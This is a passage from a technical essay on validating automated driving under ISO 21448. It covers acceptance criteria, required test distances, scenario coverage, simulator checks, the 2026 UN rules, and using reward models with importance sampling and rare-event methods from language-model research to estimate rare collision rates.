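The acceptance criterion is the highest rate of harm the developer will accept. ISO 21448 allows several ways to justify this criterion. The developer can require the system to be no worse than a comparable existing one, to prevent more harm than it causes, or to have a risk as low as reasonably possible. In the braking example, the car's rate of needless braking must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

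Engineers can use traffic statistics to set a limit on how often the car may brake needlessly. If cars in a country travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions (invented figures), there is one collision per 2 million kilometres, so the car may brake needlessly at most once over that distance. This limit is strict because most needless braking harms nobody. However, the comparison also overstates the system's benefit, because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision. Engineers can tighten the limit with a safety factor and exclude collisions in which the human driver had a good reason to brake.

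The validation target turns the limit into a test that the car can pass or fail. It applies the 3/n rule to kilometres instead of scenarios: the required distance is $-\ln \alpha$ divided by the accepted rate, where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence. With one event allowed per 2 million kilometres, the targets are:

| Confidence | Distance without needless braking |
|---|---|
| 67% | 2.2 million km |
| 95% | 6.0 million km |
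| 99% | 9.2 million km |

Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses a 67% confidence level, although the standard doesn't require any particular level. A car exactly at the limit would pass a 67% test one time in three, so an assessor who reads that a car "met its validation target" should ask for the confidence level. By their formula, raising the level from 67% to 99% takes 4.2 times the distance. They write 4.6, which would be right for a starting confidence of 63%.

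If the car brakes needlessly before the end of the fixed test, it fails the test, and the developer may have to modify it and start a new one. A sequential test, which evaluates evidence as it arrives, can continue after a failure. But at 99% confidence, its minimum distance can be shorter than the fixed test's only if the developer accepts at least a 92% chance of failing a system that is good enough.

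Each target covers one hazardous behaviour, while the developer's claim covers all serious collisions. Suppose engineers list ten behaviours and allow each a tenth of the total limit, or 0.1 collisions per million scenarios. They would need 30 million scenarios without a serious collision to show that each behaviour meets its limit, but only 3 million to show that all serious collisions together meet the total limit. Separate targets reduce the testing needed only when the behaviour is much more common than the harm it causes, as needless braking is.

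For highly automated cars, the formula gives test distances that developers consider infeasible. A draft of ISO/TS 5083, a related standard, instead suggests that self-driving cars that can hand control back to a person need about as much road testing as current driver-assistance systems. An assessor should check whether a developer calculated its test distance from a stated limit or copied it from earlier products.

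### Known and unknown scenarios

Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, describe how ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas. The examples here are for needless braking:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: passing under a bridge at noon | Area 2: a bridge's shadow in low sun, with a car close behind |
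| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unfamiliar road marking that the planner handles well | Area 3: a reflection on wet asphalt that nobody thought to test |

Engineers aim to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios (Area 2) and unknown ones (Area 3). They test the known scenarios and modify the car until it handles them. To find unknown ones, they explore real roads and run long tests with a fleet. If a test car brakes for a reflection, that scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and engineers can work on it.

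A search can find many unknown scenarios and still leave most undiscovered. A scenario type that occurs with probability $p$ has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of not appearing in $n$ random scenarios. If there are 1,000 unknown types, each occurring once in 10 million scenarios, the developer will have seen only about 95 of them after a million scenarios. The other 905 together account for about 90 scenarios per million. If the planner has a serious collision in just over 1% of those, the developer's claim is false.

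### Turning a hazard into tests

Testers describe scenarios at four levels of detail, which Zhao and colleagues define as functional, abstract, logical and concrete. For the bridge:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | "The car drives towards a bridge's shadow in low sun while another car follows closely." |
| Abstract | The same situation in a formal language that software can read |
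| Logical | Speed 50–110 km/h; sun 5–30° above the horizon; gap to the following car 5–40 m |
| Concrete | Speed 85 km/h; sun at 12°; gap of 14 m |

Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test, so someone has to choose values from the ranges in the logical scenario. One way is to test every combination on a grid, which takes 1,000 tests for three parameters with ten values each. But a realistic scenario needs more parameters, such as road surface, shadow width and traffic, and ten parameters with ten values each would take 10 billion tests.

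A coarser grid needs fewer tests but assumes that the car behaves similarly between the points. If the planner brakes needlessly only when the sun is between 11° and 13°, a grid with 5° steps misses the problem. Betschinske and colleagues note that researchers have shown this assumption to be false in general, and that a survey of the field found no method for ensuring that it holds.

Testers can also draw values at random, according to how often they occur on the road, or use an optimiser to search for values that make the car fail. Random draws give an estimate of how often the car fails in that logical scenario. An optimiser finds more failures, but testers can't infer the failure rate from the share of its tests that fail unless they correct for how it selected those tests.

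### Combining groups into a failure rate

Test results from separate groups combine through the weighted sum from the first section. Suppose the developer uses the same three groups and draws tests at random within each one. The planner has no serious collisions, but nobody has tested it with debris at night:

| Group | Share of all scenarios | Clean tests | Most it could add to the failure rate |
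|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 95% | 2,850,000 | 1 per million |
| Turning across traffic | 4.99% | 150,000 | 1 per million |
| Debris on the road at night | 0.01% | 0 | 100 per million |

The first two limits come from the 3/n rule. For debris, no test rules out a planner that crashes every time, so the limit is the group's whole share. The bound on the total is about 101 per million. (The tested groups contribute 1 rather than 2, because a planner at its limit in both would have only a 0.25% chance of passing both sets of tests.)

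Running 300 debris tests without a failure would lower the bound from 101 to 1 per million. The best argument for scenario-based testing is that a developer can stage those 300 encounters on a test track, rather than wait for them to occur in about 3 million scenarios on ordinary roads. Scenario-based testing doesn't reduce the total number of tests, though. Each group still needs its share of the 3 million, and most of those are lane-following, so savings have to come from cheap simulation or from other evidence about the common groups.

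The result also depends on each group's share of scenarios. If debris is twice as common as the developer thinks, the bound from the 300 tests is 2 per million. If one scenario in 100,000 fits none of the three groups, those scenarios alone could add as much as 10 per million. Tuning can also change the shares. Betschinske and colleagues cite a warning by Putze and colleagues that an automated system influences the situations it gets into. For example, if a planner is tuned to keep a larger gap to the car ahead, other cars may cut in more often.

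### Coverage and the missing stopping rule

Developers often report coverage, the share of a list or grid of scenarios that they have tested. Zhao and colleagues argue that coverage doesn't give a defensible rule for when to stop testing, partly because the size of the grid cells is arbitrary. Betschinske and colleagues looked for published thresholds for sufficient coverage and found none. Coverage also doesn't estimate the remaining risk. If a planner passes one random test in each of 1,000 equally common cells, coverage is 100%, but the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3,000 per million scenarios.

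A developer can also find and fix many faults without making the car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing 100 of these prevents about one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Rare faults still matter in a large fleet, since 5,000 cars in constant use would expose a 5,000-year bug about once a year. An assessor who is told that testing uncovered 100 faults should therefore ask how often each would have caused a failure in service.

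Scenario-based testing isn't always better at finding the important faults either. Zhao and colleagues compare it with random driving by calculating the failure rate that remains after engineers fix whatever each method finds. The answer depends on where the fault is. With 3,000 tests and the three groups above, the chances of finding a fault are:

| Fault | 1,000 tests per group | 3,000 random tests |
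|---|---|---|
| Fails in 1 of 200 encounters with night-time debris | 99% | 0.15% |
| Fails in 1 of 1,000 lane-following scenarios | 63% | 94% |

The second fault causes about 1,900 times as many failures on the road. A developer therefore needs both kinds of testing, and the number of tests per group should depend on how common the group is as well as how dangerous it looks.

### Whether the simulator matches the road

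Most scenario tests run in a simulator, which adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues propose checking whether the simulator gives about the same failure rate as road testing. In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points, but reach only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises this to 91%. After engineers improve the simulator, it gives 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes the check.

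The example then uses the approved simulator to run 50,000 scenarios, which give a near-miss rate of 2.83% with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies only to the simulator. Given the permitted difference of 2 points between simulator and road, the rate on the road could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5%. The 500 road scenarios alone had already given a range of about 1.8% to 5%, so the extra simulation added very little information about the road.

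The check is even weaker for serious collisions. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is 20,000 per million, and 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no serious collisions. A simulator in which cars can't collide would match that record perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that trust in a simulator must also come from evidence about its physical models and development. They add that the two rates can match even when the failures differ, and that a hazard missing from the simulator is much worse than a simulated failure that never happens on the road.

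A better way to assess needless braking is to replay recorded sensor data to the tuned planner and count how often it would have braked on a clear road. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice. It can replace a new road test after each software change if engineers have validated the replay and the sensors stay the same. Replay works less well for collisions because the recorded traffic can't react when the new planner does something different.

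### When a driving model starts to fail, and how badly

In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both employees of the chip company NVIDIA, studied a known hazard, poor camera images. They tested Alpamayo R1, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images into a planned trajectory and a written explanation, on 1,996 real driving clips. They applied each of eight disturbances separately to every clip, including fog, darkening and four levels of random pixel noise, which gave 15,968 pairs of a clip and a disturbance.

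For each type of scenario, one study found the highest noise level at which the model's average error stayed within 15% of its error on clean images. The study also took the 5,443 pairs in which the disturbance changed the written explanation, sorted them into six bands by how far the planned trajectory moved, and treated the top two bands as severe.

| Scenario | Highest noise level within the limit | Pairs with a changed explanation | Severe share of those pairs |
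|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-keeping | 50 | 26% | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 50 | 39% | 3.0% |
| Passing | 70 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 70 | 28% | 6.8% |
| Stop signals | 70 | 25% | 11.8% |
| Intersections | 70 | 36% | 8.8% |

The noise limit across all the clips was 50. A single limit would not show that stop signals tolerate more noise than lane-keeping but have about four times the share of severe changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that an operational design domain (ODD) should give separate figures for when the planner starts to fail and how severely it fails in each type of scenario.

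The idea is useful, but the noise limits are uncertain. When the researchers resampled the clips, stop signals reached 70 only 56% of the time, and intersections only 58%. The 15% rule also allows more error where the model was already less accurate, about 0.37 metres at stop signals and 0.20 metres in lane-keeping. The paper describes failures at intersections as rare, but the explanation changed more often there than in lane-keeping.

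An assessor couldn't calculate a failure rate from these results because the study didn't record collisions, and it added fog or noise to every clip without estimating how often such conditions occur in service. The severe bands only approximate danger, since a trajectory can move a long way and still be safe.

### Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

Finally, the developer reviews the evidence and argues that the residual risk meets the acceptance criterion. For needless braking, the argument might combine an analysis of triggering conditions, tests of the bridge scenario, and 6 million kilometres of road driving without an event.

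The developer may also rely on redundancy. Suppose a separate, simpler system can stop the car whenever the planner misses an obstacle. If each system misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a million. The developer could support each one-in-1,000 limit with about 3,700 tests without a miss. But if both systems use the same camera and the backup therefore misses 1% of the obstacles that the planner misses, the combined rate is ten per million. Most of the developer's effort therefore has to go into showing that the failures are independent.

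ISO 21448 also requires a plan for monitoring cars in use, including checks of the risk estimate made at release. If the developer accepted one needless braking event per 2 million kilometres and the fleet records eight in its first 2 million, the estimate was almost certainly wrong. Monitoring can reveal this only after the cars are on the road, so it doesn't replace the evidence needed for release.

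### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to the UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible and that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor the car after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver.

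A co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's reading of the January draft, also found no single performance threshold. The developer therefore chose its own limit of one serious collision per million scenarios, and it has to justify both the limit and the evidence for meeting it.

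Reports differ on when the rules take effect because there are two legal instruments. The Korea Herald, carrying an AFP report, describes separate votes on the same set of requirements:

| | UN Regulation | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Recognition of other countries' approvals | Yes | No |
| Entry into force | About 30 January 2027, if adopted | Reported in June as about a month away |

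The draft UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, is not yet in force. The January date follows from a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, which gives the treaty's parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day. UN News's estimate of "roughly one month" probably refers to the Global Technical Regulation, since Global Issues' copy of the story, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), links to that document.

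The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement, under which countries put the requirements into their own law. China is already drafting more detailed mandatory standards, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). An assessor therefore needs to know where the developer plans to sell the car to determine which rules apply.

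### Where comparison labels fit

Comparison labels can contribute to several steps of a SOTIF analysis:

| Step | What comparison labels can add | What the step still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the function | Which acceptable manoeuvre people prefer | A definition of acceptable |
| Assess hazards | An order of severity | The chance of each injury |
| Find triggering conditions | Scenes worth investigating | Engineering analysis and tests |
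| Set the acceptance criterion | Nothing | A maximum rate and a reason for it |
| Test known scenarios | Whether people prefer the modified car's driving | Pass/fail results |
| Search for unknown scenarios | Ideas for where to look | Driving in representative conditions |
| Estimate residual risk | Nothing | Failure counts and scenario shares |
| Monitor in use | Signs that driving has changed | Crash and intervention records |

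Preference comparisons are most useful for choosing among acceptable manoeuvres. If a car can pass safely under a bridge at 60 or 70 km/h, people's preferences are a good reason to pick one speed over the other. Annotators can also rank outcomes, for example by judging that a rear-end collision at 40 km/h is worse than one at 20 km/h. But the developer needs injury data to estimate how often either collision would seriously hurt someone.

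Labels can also help engineers find hazards they have missed. If annotators keep rejecting the planner's trajectory near bridges, someone should watch those clips and may discover the needless braking. Someone should also review pairs on which annotators disagreed or answered "both bad". Labels used this way suggest tests, and the safety case cites the test results as evidence rather than the labels.

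Comparison labels don't determine a failure rate, so they don't provide the residual-risk estimate. An assessor can check a safety case by removing comparison labels from its residual-risk argument. If the remaining evidence doesn't support a rate of one serious collision per million scenarios, the developer needs more failure data.

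## Using a preference-trained model to find and count rare failures

A developer can use a reward model to choose which scenarios to test, and an independent check to decide which tests ended in failure. In the best case, this cuts the number of tests from millions to about a thousand. But the failure count will be too low if the reward model directs testing away from some failures, and ruling that out takes millions of ordinary tests.

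### Separating the search from the count

A score can guide a search for failures as long as it is lower, on average, in scenarios closer to failure. A model can learn such a score from comparisons, because annotators who have never seen a collision can still prefer the plan that leaves a cyclist more room. But counting failures requires an absolute label, such as a simulator's collision record plus a person's decision about whether the planner was at fault.

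*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on language models, separates the two in the same way. It also explains why nobody has a perfect search guide. Such a guide would score a half-finished output by its chance of going on to fail, but before the output begins, that chance is the failure rate being estimated. Training a model to predict it is difficult because ordinary runs contain so few failures. A reward model partly avoids this shortage because it can learn from comparisons between trajectories that didn't fail.

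### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing failures more often than they occur and weighting each draw to recover the true rate. If $q(x)$ is the probability that the search draws scenario $x$, the weighted sum for the failure rate can be rewritten as

$$\theta = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x)$$

The developer draws $n$ scenarios from $q$, runs the planner in each, and computes

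$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, F_i$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if the planner failed in draw $i$ and 0 if it didn't.

The reward model affects only $q$. One option is to make $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)\,e^{-r(x)/T}$, where $r(x)$ is the score of the planner's trajectory in scenario $x$ and a smaller $T$ favours low scores more strongly. This resembles the formula for the best tuned controller, with the sign of the reward reversed. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out this link between preference tuning and rare-event sampling. If the planner fails once per million scenarios and every failure scores 11.6 points below everything else, then with $T = 1$ failures make up about 10% of the draws.

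With plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by the true rate $\theta$) is $\sqrt{(1-\theta)/(n\theta)}$ for $n$ trials. At a true rate of one in a million, reducing the relative error to 10% takes about 100 million trials, which would contain about 100 failures. If failures instead make up 10% of draws and all have the same weight, that weight is $0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001$. The relative error is then $\sqrt{0.9/(0.1\,n)}$, so 900 draws are enough to reduce it to 10%. About 90 of them would be failures, and the estimate would be $90 \times 0.00001 / 900$, or one in a million.

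A search this good would also help a safe planner pass. The planner in the earlier table, which causes 0.7 serious collisions per million scenarios, would usually fail the direct test of 3 million scenarios. With 900 weighted draws, the 95% upper limit on its rate would usually be about 0.8 per million, which meets the claim.

The 900 draws don't include the computation needed for the search. The developer has to score the planner's trajectory in many scenarios to find the low-scoring ones, and estimate the constant that makes the search probabilities add up to 1. The method saves computation if scoring a plan takes much less of it than simulating what happens next. The weights also depend on $p(x)$, so the developer still needs accurate scenario shares.

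False alarms matter much more here than in ordinary testing. In the example, each failure has a weight of 0.00001, but each harmless draw has a weight of about 1.1, because the search draws harmless scenarios slightly less often than they occur. If the check mistakes a single harmless draw for a collision, the estimate jumps from 1 to more than 1,200 per million. With only about 90 reported failures, people can review them all.

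### When the search misses failures

A poor reward model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the search has some chance of drawing every failure. An unbiased estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the test. The developer runs the test only once, so the single estimate can still be far from the true value.

Suppose half of the planner's collisions happen after plans that look smooth because the planner never detected the pedestrian. The reward model scores these plans well, so the search never draws them. The other half make up 10% of the draws, as before. After 900 draws, the developer reports 0.5 collisions per million with a relative error of 10%, while the true rate is 1 per million. More draws would reduce the reported error, but the estimate would stay near 0.5.

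If the search draws the smooth-looking collisions once per 100 million draws, the estimate is unbiased again, but only about one in 110,000 tests of this size would include any of them. That test would give an estimate of about 56,000 collisions per million, while the rest would give about half the true rate.

Preference tuning makes this problem more likely, because it favours behaviour that the reward model overrates. In the earlier cyclist example, the dangerous manoeuvre scored 0.8 points above the planner's other trajectories, so with $T = 1$ a search for low scores would sample it less than half as often as it occurs in ordinary driving. The developer should therefore search with a reward model that wasn't used for tuning, ideally one fitted to different annotators' judgements of different scenes.

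The developer can limit the weights by drawing a share $\alpha$ of its scenarios from the operational distribution. No weight can then exceed $1/\alpha$, which is 2 for an even mix. But the developer then has to find the smooth-looking collisions through these ordinary draws alone. Estimating the total rate to within 10% would take about 50 million ordinary draws, half as many as plain sampling needs.

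A bound takes fewer scenarios than an estimate, but the search still saves little testing. Even if the developer treats the 0.5 per million from the search as exact, it must show that unvisited failures add less than another 0.5. By the 3/n rule, that takes 6 million ordinary scenarios without a failure of the unvisited kind, twice as many as the direct test. The longer test's one advantage is that the planner would be sure to pass it if the search had found every kind of failure, whereas a planner with 0.5 collisions per million has only a 22% chance of passing the direct test.

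### Screening with a random audit

A developer can also use the reward model to choose which recordings people review. Suppose a fleet has recorded 10 million scenarios, and reviewers watch the lowest-scoring 1%, or 100,000 clips. They find two serious collisions, far more than they would expect in 100,000 random clips if the claim were true.

The reviewers then audit a random sample of the remaining 9.9 million clips to find out how many collisions the screening missed. If the audit finds none, the 95% upper limit on the rate in the whole log depends on the size of the audit:

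| Clips audited | Highest possible rate in the log |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million |
| 100,000 | 30 per million |
| 1 million | 3 per million |
| 3.1 million | 0.9 per million |

Getting the limit below one per million therefore takes about as many clips as the direct test, even though the reviewers have already watched the most suspicious ones. These limits apply only to the recorded scenarios. A claim about future driving has to allow for the fact that chance affected which scenarios the fleet recorded.

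The developer could try to avoid the audit by checking where known collisions rank. If 95 of 100 known collisions score in the lowest 1%, the screening seems to miss about 5% of collisions. But if engineers found those 100 collisions by looking at low scores, the test will make the screening look better than it is.

### Rates measured on language models

Researchers have tested rare-event methods more thoroughly on language models, which can produce millions of outputs with little compute and give the exact probability of each one. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center drew random inputs, such as strings of English words, and estimated how often a small model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token.

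The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to be useful. To estimate the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. A one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the estimates for the rarest tokens are rough.

Two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Two other methods extrapolated to the rare event from the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, so they didn't need an example of it. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it tends to fail when the search finds no input that triggers the event.

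*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling frequently gave an estimate of exactly zero, while the best extrapolation method tended to overestimate. It also points out that the original comparison adjusted each method's estimates using the known true rates, which a developer wouldn't have. The paper's own method had less bias but relied on an assumed distribution of the model's activations, and whether it beat the best extrapolation method depended on how heavily the scoring penalised underestimates. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a safety claim, so an assessor should treat an estimate of zero as a failed search until other evidence supports it.

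Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied harmful answers to fixed questions, which are closer to real failures. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when the model gave 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer.

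To estimate these rates with fewer answers, the team changed each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled from this unsafe version and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

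The check doesn't cover rates much lower than that, because the team compared its estimates with 10,000 direct answers per question and left out questions for which none of those answers was harmful. Its lowest published estimates, such as five in a trillion for one question put to the model Phi-4, are therefore unchecked. A reworded version of that question had an estimated rate of 1.5 in a thousand, about 300 million times higher. If planners are similarly sensitive to small changes, a low failure rate in one concrete scenario is weak evidence about slightly different scenarios.

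The team also mixed the original model into the unsafe one, but separately for each token, so the per-token limits on the weights multiply across an answer, as caps on single driving decisions do across a scenario. With an even mix, the weight of a 100-token answer could in principle reach $2^{100}$. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer would keep every weight below 2. For the same reason, a developer who mixes searches for driving should choose once per scenario, not at each time step.

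An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. The comparison with direct sampling can't reveal those mistakes, because the same judge labelled both sets of answers. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, both methods will give a harm rate of at least about one in 1,000, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

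### Reaching a rare event in stages

Another approach breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. The paper's method, RareTrap, needs only a model's prompts and answers, so it works on commercial systems.

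For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the team started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. It then made small changes to those prompts to produce 900 more whose answers were at least as long as the shortest one kept, so each new set of 1,000 represented the longest tenth of the one before. After three such steps, about 23% of the final set reached the target of 6,000 tokens, which gave an estimated rate of $0.1^3 \times 0.23$, or about 2.3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would have found fewer than one such answer on average.

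In four settings where Eshra and colleagues also sampled directly, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates that those checks covered. They also warn that their prompts are artificial, so their figures don't estimate how often long answers occur in real use. For Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of highly repetitive answers was 5% with one way of generating prompts and 0.09% with another.

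A driving team could use the reward model's score to define the stages. Reaching an event with a rate of one per million would take about 5,500 runs. But RareTrap uses the same measure, such as answer length, to guide the search and define the event, so an answer can't reach 6,000 tokens without passing the earlier cut-offs. A planner, however, can have a serious collision without getting a low score, and that collision would be missing from the count.

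*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) shifts the sampling budget towards partial outputs that look more likely to end in the rare event. The method samples only from the original model, so it doesn't require building an unsafe version. The driving equivalent would be to run more continuations of a scenario whose first few seconds look dangerous.

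Dorman and colleagues used a related method to look for unusually hard-to-read stories from a small model that writes children's stories. They compared the results with 4.2 million directly sampled stories. Their method estimated probabilities far too small for the direct sample to measure, but doubling the length of the runs changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

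| Study | Rarest rates estimated | Check by direct sampling | What decides that the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion inputs | The model's top token |
| Angell and colleagues | 5 in a trillion | 10,000 answers per question | An automated judge |
| Eshra and colleagues | About 2 in 10,000 | Four settings | A formula for length or repetition |
| Dorman and colleagues | Far below the direct sample's range | 4.2 million stories | A readability formula |

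Dorman and colleagues also suggest using reward models to guide searches for events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, because a search needs a score that changes gradually as the event gets closer.

### Extreme-value forecasting

A forecast extends a small test to a much larger number of uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to it. If $G(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent queries exceeds $\tau$ is

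$$1 - G(\tau)^n$$

Suppose one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 1%. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including such a query, but a million queries in real use will almost certainly include one. Extreme-value theory describes the shapes that the top end of a distribution usually takes. The forecaster fits one of these shapes to the highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extends it beyond them.

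Angell and colleagues tried this on 7,725 questions, made by rewording each of 309 originals 25 times. They used 30% of the questions to forecast the highest risks among the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. But if they split the rewordings individually, nearly every original had rewordings in both groups, which is an easier test than forecasting risks for new kinds of question.

A forecast also assumes that the test contains the start of the tail. If the developer's test scenarios include no night-time debris, the fitted curve describes only other hazards. Jones and colleagues suggest checking this assumption in future work. They prefer forecasting to a search in some respects, because a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others if it covers the wrong cases.

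Planners pose a further difficulty. If a planner always responds the same way to a fully specified scenario, its elicitation probability in that scenario is either 0 or 1. The developer would have to forecast a physical measure instead, such as the smallest distance to another road user, which, unlike a reward-model score, has a known value at impact.

### Stress testing and accelerated testing of driving systems

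In driving research, "accelerated testing" often means importance sampling in a simulator. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) cites studies that applied it to lane changes and to cars cutting in. Both maneuvers suit this method because a few numbers, such as the gap and the closing speed, describe most of the danger, and traffic recordings show how often each value occurs.

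Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely path to a failure (*Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018). A reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the planner's surroundings, for example by making other cars brake. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the algorithm's reward depends on how likely those actions are and whether a failure occurred. The search produces a plausible way for the planner to crash, which engineers can study and fix.

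The failure rate is the total probability of all failure paths, not just the most likely one. If the most likely path has a probability of one in 10 billion, there could be 100,000 less likely ones that together cause several collisions per million scenarios. A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the planner is safe, since *Adaptive Stress Testing* notes that methods of this kind generally can't prove that no failures exist.

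One version of the method looks for cases where a new system fails and the old one doesn't. A developer could use it to search for collisions that preference tuning introduced. Detailed simulators make such searches slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) found failures in a simple simulator and then adapted them to a detailed one. This took far fewer detailed simulation steps.

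*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) comes closest to using people's judgements to guide a search for driving failures. People labelled moments in simulated highway driving as dangerous or not, and the researchers trained a classifier on the labels. The search controlled the eight cars nearest to the automated one and earned more reward for moments classified as dangerous. When the classification was uncertain, the search relied more on the distance to the car ahead.

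In one of two test set-ups, the median share of unsafe moments in the crashes that the search found was 32%, compared with 21% for a search that used only the distance. A separate set of formal driving rules determined which moments were unsafe, so the classifier wasn't used to evaluate its own results. The study shows that human labels can lead a search to crashes that involve more dangerous driving. But the labels were absolute judgments rather than comparisons, and the study gives no failure rate because the search didn't weight its results.

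No published study seems to have used a reward model fitted to human comparisons to search for a planner's rare failures, though the literature is scattered and one may exist. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) uses preferences to generate difficult driving scenarios, but those preferences may come from rules rather than people. *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (2024) used human feedback to identify which failures of image generators mattered, but people gave it only one to four times, after the search.

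A developer can first test the idea on a failure common enough to count directly. If the planner brakes needlessly in one of every 1,000 simulated scenarios, 100,000 random runs will measure that rate to within about 10%. The developer can then compare that rate with an estimate from the reward model's search. If the estimate is much lower, the search is probably missing failures. If the two agree, the search works for needless braking, but it may still miss a collision that happens once per million scenarios.
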